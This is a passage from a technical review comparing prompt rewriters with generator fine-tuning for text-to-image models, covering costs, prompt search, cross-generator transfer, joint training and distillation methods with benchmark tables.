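Training the small rewriter with a frozen FLUX.1-dev takes 60 GB of memory by this count, less than half of what fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev takes. This advantage disappears with the 70-billion-parameter rewriter. Chen and colleagues reduced the memory needed with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and it worked about as well as training all the weights. But LoRA can also reduce the memory needed to fine-tune a generator, so rewriting saves memory mainly when the rewriter is smaller than the generator.

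### Closed generators

Training a rewriter requires only finished images from the generator, so a developer can train one for a commercial generator that is available only through an online interface. Hao and colleagues pointed this out in 2022, contrasting their approach with methods that learn vectors instead of words, which need access to the model's internals. A closed generator can be fine-tuned only if its owner offers that service, so many outside developers can use rewriting but not fine-tuning.

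At an assumed price of four cents per image, RePrompt's 12,000 images would cost $480 and POET's 300,000 would cost $12,000. These totals exclude any cost of scoring the images.

A closed service also gives the developer less control. It may not let the developer set the starting noise, which Qwen-Image-PE's training keeps the same within each group of images. The owner may update the generator during training. Some services also rewrite prompts themselves, as OpenAI's did with DALL-E 3. A rewriter trained on such a service would adapt to the hidden rewriter as well as the generator. Developers can avoid these problems by training the rewriter on an open generator and then using it on the closed one, if it works on both.

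### The cost of each request

A fine-tuned generator takes no longer to use than the original. A rewriter adds a language-model call to each request. Wu and colleagues measured the delay on one A100 GPU:

| Method | Seconds per image | GenEval (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 20 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev with RePrompt | 30 | 0.76 |
| FLUX.1-dev with Idea2Img | 140 | 0.69 |

Idea2Img uses GPT-4V to look at draft images and revise the prompt repeatedly. Wu and colleagues describe RePrompt as an order of magnitude faster, but it is less than five times as fast.

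RePrompt adds ten seconds, or 50%, to the time FLUX.1-dev takes to generate one image. If the user generates four images one after another from the same rewrite, the increase is only 12.5%. With a generator that takes three seconds per image, the same delay would more than quadruple the wait for one image, so a slow rewriter is harder to justify with a faster generator. RePrompt is slow for a model with 3 billion parameters partly because it writes out its reasoning first.

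Better rewriters tend to be larger. The larger Qwen-Image-PE model uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but the server must still hold all of them in memory. At two bytes per parameter, they take up almost 800 GB, compared with 18 GB for the smaller model.

### A break-even example

Fine-tuning has a higher one-off cost, and rewriting has a charge on every request. If fine-tuning costs F, training the rewriter costs T and each rewrite costs c, the two totals are equal after

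N = (F − T) / c requests.

Suppose that:

- A GPU-hour costs $2.
- Training the rewriter takes 48 GPU-hours, as for RePrompt, so T is $96.
- Fine-tuning takes 2,000 GPU-hours, so F is $4,000. This is a guess. Multiplying 48 by the 33-fold difference in images gives about 1,600 hours, and the rest is an allowance for the backward passes.
- Each rewrite occupies a GPU for ten seconds, so c is about $0.0056.

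The break-even point is then about 703,000 requests. A busy server can also batch requests, processing several together. If it handles ten in the same ten seconds, c falls to a tenth of its value and the break-even point rises to about 7 million requests.

| | 1,000 requests a day | 100,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first year | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Rewriter, first year | $2,100 | $203,000 |
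| Rewriter with batching, first year | $300 | $20,400 |
| Break-even | 703 days | 7 days |
| Break-even with batching | 19 years | 70 days |

Rewriting is cheaper for the small service, but fine-tuning is cheaper for the large one. A different guess about the price of fine-tuning wouldn't change this result much. Even at five times the price, the large service would recover the cost within 36 days without batching and within a year with batching. At 20 seconds per image, that service spends about $406,000 a year generating images, so a one-off cost of $4,000 would add only about 1% to its first-year spending.

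If the service already uses a language model to expand short prompts, it pays for the extra call anyway, so training that model adds only the one-off cost. Replacing the generator every six months would double the yearly cost of fine-tuning, which matters to the small service but not to the large one.

Fine-tuning removes far more of the failures on GenEval than prompt rewriting does, a difference these cost calculations also leave out. A developer who needs that level of accuracy can't get it by spending more on a rewriter.

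### Searching for a new prompt each time

A developer can also skip training and search for a good prompt on each request. OPT2I, a method from 2024, gives a language model the best prompts so far and asks for better ones. It also gives the model the score for each of DSG's yes-or-no questions, so the model can revise the prompt to fix a specific error, such as the missing garbage bag.

RATTPO, the search method by Kim and colleagues, receives only the total score, so its language model has to guess what raises it. Using one guess per round instead of four lowered the final ImageReward score from 1.191 to 1.124.

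To reduce the effect of luck, the program makes ten images from each prompt, using the same ten noise patterns every time. A full search covers 160 prompts and so takes up to 1,600 images. Kim and colleagues then scored the winning prompt on ten new noise patterns:

| Method | Images per search | ImageReward | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 0 | 0.813 | 0.475 |
| Best of 16 Promptist rewrites | 160 | 1.092 | 0.552 |
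| Best of 16 PAG rewrites | 160 | 1.018 | 0.508 |
| Best of 160 paraphrases | 1,600 | 1.062 | 0.617 |
| OPT2I | 1,600 | 0.827 | 0.643 |
| RATTPO, half budget | 800 | 1.156 | 0.639 |
| RATTPO, full budget | 1,600 | 1.191 | 0.650 |

OPT2I optimized for DSG score in both columns, which explains its poor ImageReward result. RATTPO matched OPT2I on DSG without access to the separate questions.

On ImageReward, Promptist achieved 74% of RATTPO's gain with a tenth of the images. It also beat the best of 160 paraphrases by GPT-5.6 Luna, although Promptist is a version of GPT-2 that learned from a different reward. On DSG, it achieved only 44% of RATTPO's gain, probably because its reward put little weight on details. A modern trained rewriter might do much better than Promptist, so the table can't show whether training or searching is better in general. Promptist's scores also come from the best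 of 16 rewrites, while a user would normally get only one.

Some of RATTPO's gain comes from fitting prompts to the scorer. When Kim and colleagues used a different model to answer the DSG questions, the gain fell by about a quarter, from 0.175 to 0.131.

Searching was practical in these tests because SDXL-Turbo makes an image in a single denoising step. With FLUX.1-dev, which takes 20 seconds per image, a search of 1,600 images would take almost nine hours on one A100. RePrompt's whole training used as many images as seven and a half such searches, and POET's used as many as 188. For a service with many users, searching would almost immediately require more images than training.

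Searching makes more sense for a single important picture, such as a poster, or when the reward keeps changing. RATTPO can optimize for one person's taste without retraining. Kim and colleagues note that adapting Promptist to a new reward would mean repeating 80 GPU-days of work.

### Using a rewriter with another generator

A trained rewriter is worth more if it still works when the developer changes generators. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-PE with Qwen-Image-2.1 and tested it on four other generators. These are the scores on Qwen-Image-Bench:

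| Generator | User prompt | Generator's own rewriter | Qwen-Image-PE, 9 billion | Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 50.52 | – | 53.05 | 54.38 |
| Krea 2 Turbo | 49.76 | – | 55.06 | 56.28 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.48 | 48.59 | 51.04 | 51.66 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 51.07 | 56.36 | 57.81 | 59.10 |

The gains range from 2.53 to 8.03 points. On FLUX 3 Image Klein, both versions helped slightly more than they did on the generator they had trained with. Both also beat the rewriters supplied with HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein.

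Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen-Image-PE learned general principles of visual design, not the caption style of one generator. That may be partly right, but many recent generators learn from long captions written by vision-language models, so a style that suits one may suit the others. Beating the supplied rewriters doesn't show which explanation is right either, because those rewriters use different language models and training.

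Those other rewriters also improve scores on generators other than their own. FLUX 3 Image Klein's rewriter raised its own generator's score by 5.29 points and Qwen-Image-2.1's by 5.54. Tencent's larger rewriter was less effective on Qwen-Image-2.1, adding 2.77 points compared with 4.11 on its own generator.

A better test compares a borrowed rewriter with a similar one trained for the target generator. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both did this on GenEval:

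| Experiment | Target generator | No rewriter | Borrowed rewriter | Rewriter trained for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRL | SANA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| PromptRL | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| POET | FLUX.1-schnell | 0.67 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.75 |
| POET | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.70 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.76 |

When used with generators it wasn't trained for, PromptRL's rewriter kept 57% of the possible gain on SANA and 76% on Stable Diffusion 3. In the POET experiment, three rewriters trained for other generators did about as well on each generator as the one trained for it.

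The difference may come from the training. PromptRL trained its rewriter alongside a generator that was also changing, with the GenEval score as the reward. That could have taught the rewriter wording that suited one generator especially well. POET trained its rewriters using a judge with broader criteria and started from a much larger language model, so more of their benefit may come from clear, detailed prompts that any generator can use.

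RePrompt, which was trained with FLUX.1-dev, also raised the scores of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.69 to 0.75 and of the smaller generator PixArt-Σ from 0.54 to 0.62. But GPT-5, with no training for the task, reached 0.61 on PixArt-Σ. A developer with access to a strong language model might therefore gain little from reusing a specialised rewriter, although a model with 3 billion parameters is much cheaper to run.

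When a developer switches generators, the old rewriter is usually a reasonable starting point, and retraining can wait until a slightly higher score seems worth the cost. Changes to a generator's weights can't be reused in a generator with a different design.

The exception in these experiments is Janus-Pro. Its GenEval score fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with a POET rewriter, even though that rewriter had been trained with Janus-Pro. A language model that was shown examples of good rewrites, but not trained to rewrite, also lowered the score to 0.68. Yet the POET rewriter raised Janus-Pro's colour score on T2I-CompBench++ from 0.53 to 0.79. Chen and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro had overfitted to GenEval. If so, any rewriter that changed the benchmark's short, formulaic prompts would lower Janus-Pro's score.

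## Combining rewriting with fine-tuning of the generator

A developer may want both methods, because fine-tuning corrects more of a generator's mistakes than rewriting does, while a rewriter can fill in what a vague request leaves out. The fifth premise of the case for rewriting is that separate teams could fine-tune the generator and train the rewriter without undoing each other's gains.

Wang and colleagues, who presented PromptRL at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found a problem with this plan. They put an untrained rewriter, Qwen2.5-VL, in front of three generators and measured GenEval scores:

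| Generator | User prompt | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.11 |

The last two are generators that have been trained with reinforcement learning. DiffusionNFT learns by comparing good and bad finished images, without storing the denoising steps that produced them. Rewriting also lowered both generators' scores for readable text from 0.89 to 0.86, but raised Stable Diffusion 3's from 0.48 to 0.53.

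Fine-tuning still helped when combined with rewriting, since 0.81 is far above 0.63. But both fine-tuned generators did better without this rewriter.

### Prompt overfitting

Wang and colleagues blame prompt overfitting, a fine-tuned generator's loss of quality when a request is worded differently from its training prompts. Flow-GRPO learned from templated prompts much like GenEval's, such as "a photo of a couch below a vase". It could get better at placing objects for prompts worded that way without improving as much for other wordings.

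The table alone doesn't prove this, because an untrained rewriter makes mistakes, and they lower the score more when the generator is nearly always right. Suppose the rewriter spoils 12% of prompts, for example by dropping a number. Flow-GRPO would fall from 0.92 to 0.81 even if it handled the other rewrites as well as the original prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 would lose only 0.07, and clearer wording in the other prompts could more than make up for that. A rate of 12% is plausible for a small language model, since the untrained Qwen2.5-3B made FLUX.1-dev noticeably worse at counting. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the wording without introducing a rewriter's mistakes, and one of PromptRL's training experiments does this.

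### Why training needs varied images

The other problem Wang and colleagues describe affects fine-tuning even without a rewriter. GRPO learns from differences between images made for the same prompt, but newer generators tend to make nearly identical ones.

Suppose a correct image gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the generator is right 90% of the time, all eight images in a group will be correct 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Their advantages are then all zero, so the program learns nothing from that group. At a success rate of 50%, all eight rewards would match less than 1% of the time. These figures assume the images are independent. Near-copies tend to pass or fail together, so even more groups would have matching rewards.

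Reinforcement learning also gradually reduces the variety of a generator's images, for the same reasons that it makes a rewriter repetitive. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy that does not need a rewriter.

During training, Liu, Li and colleagues add noise to the vectors that represent the prompt:

noisy prompt = √w · e + η · √(1 − w) · n,

where e is the prompt's vectors, n is random noise and η sets the strength. The value of w rises as the image forms, so the noise mostly affects the layout and leaves the details alone. Combined with a reward for variety and a different way of choosing training images, this gave 4% to 81% more variety at the same level of reward. Another remedy, from the survey by Liu, He and Li, is to make more images for prompts whose rewards vary and fewer for the rest.

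Random noise is cheap, but it doesn't correspond to a sensible description of anything. A language model can supply variation that does.

### Training both models together

PromptRL trains the rewriter and the generator in the same loop, so the rewriter provides varied prompts while learning which of them work. The generator is FLUX.1-dev and the rewriter is Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For each user prompt, training goes as follows:

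1. The program sets up eight attempts. Two use the user prompt unaltered, and the rewriter writes a new prompt for each of the other six.
2. The generator makes one image per attempt, each from different starting noise.
3. A scorer, such as GenEval's object detector, rates the images. The rewriter also earns a point for following the required output format.
4. The program computes GRPO advantages across all eight attempts.
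5. It updates the rewriter using the six attempts with rewrites, and the generator using all eight.

If x is the user prompt, yᵢ a rewrite and Aᵢ an advantage, the two updates follow

rewriter: Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π_rewriter(yᵢ | x), over the six rewrites

generator: Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π_generator(imageᵢ | promptᵢ), over all eight images.

The models share rewards, but no gradient passes between them. This keeps the software simple, because each model can use its ordinary training method.

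Suppose one of the two user-prompt images is correct, along with five of the six images from rewrites. Ignoring the format point, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct image gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes both the failed rewrite and the denoising steps that followed it less probable, because the reward doesn't show whether the wording or the drawing caused the mistake. Over many groups, wording that usually fails should still receive negative advantages more often than wording that was unlucky once.

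Wang and colleagues compared this with training only the generator, which they allowed twice as many images:

| Training | Prompt at test time | GenEval | Readable text | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only, twice the images | User prompt | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| Joint | User prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
| Joint | Rewrite | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

On GenEval, joint training needed about half as many rollouts as Flow-GRPO to reach the level at which Flow-GRPO levelled off. The saving in compute is smaller, because joint training also has to run and train a language model with 3 billion parameters.

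The middle row, with the rewriter switched off, shows how much of the gain comes from the generator itself. Most of the improvement over generator-only training remains for readable text and PickScore. For GenEval, three of the four extra points depend on the rewriter, which raises the position score from 0.93 to 0.99 and the counting score from 0.95 to 0.99. Training used GenEval's own scoring, so these near-perfect results are weaker evidence of performance on ordinary requests.

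The same loop can also train on several rewards at once. Each training prompt is tagged with the scorer for its images, and the program compares images only with others rated by that scorer. One pair of models trained this way scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 on readable text and 23.94 on PickScore, slightly below the three pairs each trained on one reward.

### Keeping the user prompt in training

Two unaltered prompts in every group of eight may look like a minor detail, but Wang and colleagues found that a lot depends on it. They varied the number and tested each generator on GenEval's own prompts, with no rewriter:

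| User prompts kept, out of eight | GenEval | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

This is the cleaner test of prompt overfitting because every generator received the original prompts, so a rewriter couldn't have spoiled them. The generator trained only on rewrites still scored 11 points lower than the one that also saw two user prompts per group. But it had learned more than the rewriter's style. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 before training, so about 60% of the gain carried over to wording absent from training.

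Oddly, keeping one user prompt worked worse than keeping none. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewriter soon finds better wording, so the single image from the user prompt ranks last in its group. If the other seven images are correct and this one is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. Training then discourages what the generator makes from user prompts but gives it no successful example to follow. Keeping two user prompts can provide that example, because one image can succeed while the other fails.

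That is only a partial explanation, since a single user prompt sometimes succeeds and two sometimes both fail. The difference between 0.83 and 0.77 could also be partly due to chance, but the jump to 0.94 is probably too large for that.

A developer who fine-tunes a generator to work with a rewriter should therefore keep some original user prompts in the training data, especially if users can turn the rewriter off. The right number of these prompts may differ for other generators and benchmarks, because this experiment covers only one of each.

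### Image editing

Wang and colleagues also applied joint training to FLUX.1-Kontext, which edits an existing picture according to an instruction. The rewriter sees the picture too, so it can turn a vague instruction into one that names the objects in the scene. EditReward, a model trained to match human judgements of edits, supplied the scores:

| System | Average | Changing an attribute | Removing an object |
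|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 1.19 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| With an untrained rewriter | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| After joint training, no rewriter | 1.36 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| After joint training, with the rewriter | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.24 |

The final score, reached after training on only 60,000 images, is higher than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (1.37). But EditReward supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the improvement might be smaller under a different judge.

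In the second row, an untrained rewriter greatly lowered the scores of a generator that Wang and colleagues had not yet fine-tuned. Bad rewrites can clearly lower scores even without fine-tuning, so prompt overfitting may account for only part of Flow-GRPO's fall from 0.92 to 0.81.

### Dependence on one rewriter

Joint training makes the rewriter and the generator partly dependent on each other. When Wang and colleagues replaced PromptRL's rewriter with another language model, Qwen-3, the GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, which is lower than the 0.94 the generator gets with no rewriter.

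Wang and colleagues describe this as part of the design, because they intend people to use the two models as one system. That's reasonable for a company that ships both, but it counts against the fifth premise, because switching to a better language model later could make the pictures worse until the team retrains the generator.

PromptRL's rewriter still helps generators it never trained with, but its generator does badly with an unfamiliar rewriter. Wang and colleagues suggest that training the generator with several language models at once might reduce this problem, but they haven't tried it.

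Their results also leave open the simple alternative of fine-tuning the generator first and then training a rewriter for it. The rewriter that lowered Flow-GRPO's score was untrained. In principle, a trained rewriter never has to do worse than no rewriter, because it can learn to copy the original prompt when that works best. A rewriter that learned from Flow-GRPO's own images could do this and keep the score at 0.92.

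Rewriting can make results worse in practice, as POET's rewriter did with Janus-Pro, presumably because its training prompts and judge differed from the benchmark's. A rewriter learns to leave short, formulaic prompts alone only if its training includes such prompts and its reward penalizes rewrites that make the results worse.

### Two earlier attempts

Researchers had combined the two kinds of training before PromptRL. In *Prompt Optimizer of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Abstract Concept Understanding*, Fan, Li and colleagues at Walmart (2024) trained the rewriter and the generator one after the other. They chose 500 abstract concepts, such as peace and courage, and had GPT-4 turn short prompts about them into descriptions of concrete scenes. A GPT-2 rewriter learned to imitate these descriptions. For "a group of people celebrating peace", the rewriter described a crowd in a park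 with olive branches and white doves.

The generator, SDXL, drew the doves but left out the olive branches. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the rewriter's prompts, it drew both. The average relevance score rose from 0.21 for user prompts to 0.29 with the rewriter and 0.32 after fine-tuning. The aesthetic score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 and then 0.26. The rewriter produced most of the gain in each score, perhaps because SDXL could already draw most of the objects once a prompt named them.

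Their relevance score weights the image's match with the rewrite at 0.7 and its match with the user prompt at 0.3. If the rewrite misrepresents the user's request, fine-tuning therefore trains the generator to reproduce that error more faithfully.

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator and a rewriter jointly on several rewards, including aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt. It selects the Pareto-optimal images in each batch. An image is Pareto-optimal if no other image in the batch scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. An attractive but inaccurate image and a plain but accurate one can both qualify, so the developer doesn't have to choose fixed weights for adding the rewards together.

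Lee and colleagues also saw that an image generated from a long rewrite might not match the original request, so their system guides each image with both the user prompt and the rewrite. PromptRL addresses a related problem during training by keeping two user prompts in every group.

### Moving the rewriter's benefit into the generator

A developer can also use a rewriter during training and then discard it. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Here both are copies of the same generator, but the teacher receives the rewritten prompt while the student receives the original.

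Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PE-OPSD*, first have a rewriter expand every training prompt. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The student starts from noise and makes an image using only the user prompt.
2. At each denoising step, the teacher receives the student's unfinished image, but with the rewrite as its prompt, and predicts a velocity.
3. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its velocity closer to the teacher's.
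4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The loss is the average over the steps of

ω(t) · ‖ v_student(image so far, t, user prompt) − v_teacher(image so far, t, rewrite) ‖²,

where ω(t) sets the importance of each step. The method needs no reward and no collection of pictures. It also trains the student on the unfinished images that the student itself produces, which are the kind it will meet in use. When Lin and colleagues trained on the teacher's unfinished images instead, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.770 on GenEval, compared with 0.797 for the full method.

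With GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter, they report these GenEval scores:

| Generator | User prompt | Rewrite | User prompt after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.628 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| Z-Image | 0.650 | 0.810 | 0.846 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.850 | 0.863 |

The student outperforms the rewrites it learned from, probably because it was trained on prompts in the style of GenEval and GenEval 2 and could adapt to the tests, while the rewriter was working with a generator that had not adapted.

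The improvement extends to T2I-CompBench++, where Z-Image's overall score rose from 0.53 to 0.58. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts are already long, the three generators' scores changed by less than one point out of 100. Human raters preferred the distilled Z-Image-Turbo to the original in 66% of comparisons for faithfulness and 58% for visual appeal.

Distillation also removes the delay that rewriting adds. Z-Image takes 9.7 seconds per image by itself and 43.7 seconds with Tencent's 32-billion-parameter rewriter. After distillation from that rewriter, it again takes 9.7 seconds and scores higher on GenEval (0.868) than it did with the rewriter attached (0.815).

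Z-Image-Turbo's results also show that fine-tuning doesn't always make a generator handle new wording poorly, so Flow-GRPO's results shouldn't be generalized to all fine-tuning. Z-Image-Turbo's further training had already included reinforcement learning, yet rewriting still raised its score by 11 points. Flow-GRPO's difficulty with new wording may come more from its narrow set of training prompts than from reinforcement learning itself, though no experiment here tests the effect of those prompts separately.

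### Why copying a whole rewrite can teach bad habits

Distillation passes on every change the rewrite makes, including changes nobody requested. Li and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with a system that learns from its own faulty images. A vision-language model, the critic, looks at a faulty image and writes an improved prompt. A teacher that receives this prompt then trains a student that receives only the user's prompt.

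The user prompt usually states the correct requirement already. If someone asks for four monkeys and gets three, a revised prompt that only asks for four again changes nothing, so the teacher would provide no training signal. The critic has to write a longer description to change the result. In these experiments the typical prompt grew from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of the revisions added a setting or lighting.

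Four versions of the monkey prompt, slightly shortened here, show what goes wrong:

| Symbol | Prompt |
|---|---|
| c | "four brown monkeys" (the user prompt) |
| h | "three brown monkeys" (the mistake, in the user's words) |
| r | "a family of four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset" (the critic's rewrite) |
| r̃ | "a family of three brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset" (the mistake, in the critic's words) |

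Let v(p) be the teacher's velocity for prompt p, always with the same noisy image. Copying the rewrite moves the student by v(r) − v(c), which splits into three parts:

v(r) − v(c) = [v(r) − v(r̃)] − [v(c) − v(h)] + [v(r̃) − v(h)].

The first bracket is the change from three monkeys to four in the critic's wording, and the second is the same change in the user's wording. These two largely cancel. The third bracket keeps the number at three and adds the log and the sunset, so it contains only the critic's rewriting of the scene.

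If the correction has a size of 1 in either wording and the new scenery has a size of 5, the student gets 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. The correction cancels out, so the student learns only the scenery and nothing about the fourth monkey.

Measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium broadly fit this account. Li and colleagues examined 1,146 failed images with noise added back and found that at high noise levels, where an image's layout forms, only 5.7% of the full update's energy (its squared length) lay in the direction of the correction.

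An obvious repair is to subtract v(h) instead of v(c). This gives

v(r) − v(h) = [v(r) − v(r̃)] + [v(r̃) − v(h)],

which keeps the correction but keeps the scenery too.

To make the effect easy to see, Li and colleagues instructed the critic to put warm sunset light in every rewrite. After six rounds of training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they measured how often sunset light appeared in pictures from new prompts:

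| Training | GenEval 2 | Sunset scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Copy the full rewrite | 19.4 | 82.1% |
| Full rewrite minus the mistake in the user's words | 16.0 | 99.6% |
| Hindsight Twins | 30.2 | 2.4% |

The GenEval 2 score here is a geometric mean over a prompt's requirements, so one badly missed requirement pulls it down sharply.

A critic instructed to add sunsets is an extreme case. With the ordinary critic, training the generator to copy the full rewrite left sunsets at 3.2%, but the generator still learned the critic's tendency to add scenery, and the share of pictures with a plain background fell from 62% to 48%.

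### Hindsight Twins

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Hindsight Twins, uses two prompts that differ only in the mistake. The critic writes its scene with a gap, as in "a family of ___ on a mossy log at sunset". The program fills the gap once with "four brown monkeys" and once with "three brown monkeys". The student's target is then

v(c) + λ · 2t · [v(r) − v(r̃)],

where λ, between 1 and 4 in these experiments, sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both prompts, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. The factor 2t gives more weight to the noisy early steps. For images that were already correct, the target is just v(c), which helps the student keep what it does well.

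The subtraction isn't perfect because changing "four" to "three" also alters the text encoder's vectors for the surrounding words, so the program copies those vectors from one prompt to the other. Under the sunset critic, sunset scenes on FLUX.2-klein rose to 4.7% without this step, compared with 2.0% with it.

With the ordinary critic, Li and colleagues report these GenEval 2 scores for prompts kept out of training:

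| Generator | Before | Full rewrite | Minus the mistake in the user's words | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 | 33.5 | 40.9 | 45.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 25.4 |

Hindsight Twins gained 11.4, 11.1 and 1.9 points. On FLUX.2-klein, it scored lower than the simpler subtraction after six rounds but higher after twelve (31.4 versus 29.3).

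Two further experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium support the explanation. When Li and colleagues added some of the critic's scenery back into the target, at a quarter of the correction's weight, sunset scenes rose from 2.4% to 95.4% of pictures. They also asked the critic for shorter rewrites without extra details. Under the sunset critic, copying these still produced sunsets in 75.5% of pictures. With the ordinary critic, the shorter rewrites lowered the Hindsight Twins score from 30.9 to 27.2. The critic's scene apparently helps in working out the correction, provided that the subtraction then removes it.

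The failure of full rewrites here is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Lin and colleagues got from them. Li and colleagues argue that copying a full rewrite works well for absorbing prompt enhancement in general but badly for correcting one mistake. Lin and colleagues also trained on tens of thousands of prompts, while Li and colleagues used 400 in this comparison and learned from the full rewrites only when an image had failed.

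Even so, distilling general enhancement into the generator could also teach it the rewriter's habits, such as adding sunsets that users didn't ask for. GenEval, CLIP and the preference scores in the PE-OPSD experiments weren't designed to detect this. A user can delete the sunset from a rewritten prompt or turn the rewriter off, but neither is possible once the habit is in the generator's weights. Developers should therefore check a rewriter for intent drift before distilling it.

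### Alternating between prompts and weights

*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting prompts still helps a lot after the generator has absorbed a rewriter's advice.

Their rewriter is part of an agent, a language-model system that writes a prompt, checks the image and tries again. The agent also keeps notes on what has worked, which guide its first prompt for later requests. With the generator Z-Image-Turbo frozen, they let the agent build up its notes. They then distilled its successful prompts into the generator, using a method close to that of Lin and colleagues, except that the teacher sees the user prompt as well as the rewrite. Finally they erased the notes and let the agent start again with the new generator. These are average scores on four benchmarks:

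| Generator | User prompt | Agent without notes | Agent with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.52 | 79.28 | 81.83 |
| After distillation | 65.09 | 82.33 | 84.16 |

Distillation transferred only 4.57 points of the agent's 21.31-point gain, or 21%. The share was 33% on GenEval and 38% on GenEval 2, which test objects, numbers and positions. It was 19% on WISE and 15% on R2I-Bench, which require knowledge or reasoning. This makes sense because a generator can learn to separate objects more clearly, but it can't easily learn to look up facts or work through a puzzle. Some of the agent's gain also comes from checking and retrying, which better wording can't replace.

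The agent without notes added 18.76 points before distillation and 17.24 afterwards, so the generator still benefited almost as much from better prompts. But Flow-GRPO's generator got worse with rewriting. These results favour improving the prompts first, distilling them into the weights, and then adapting the rewriter to the new generator, if a developer wants to keep using one.

The evidence for that order is limited. It comes from one generator and one full cycle, and the new notes didn't help on every benchmark. On R2I-Bench, they lowered the score from 73.68 to 69.45.

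More cycles could also strengthen bad habits. When Li and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest student after every round, the version that subtracted only the mistake in the user's words was producing 98% sunset scenes within two rounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues distil whole prompts without removing the scenery an agent adds, and their four benchmarks aren't designed to detect such a habit.
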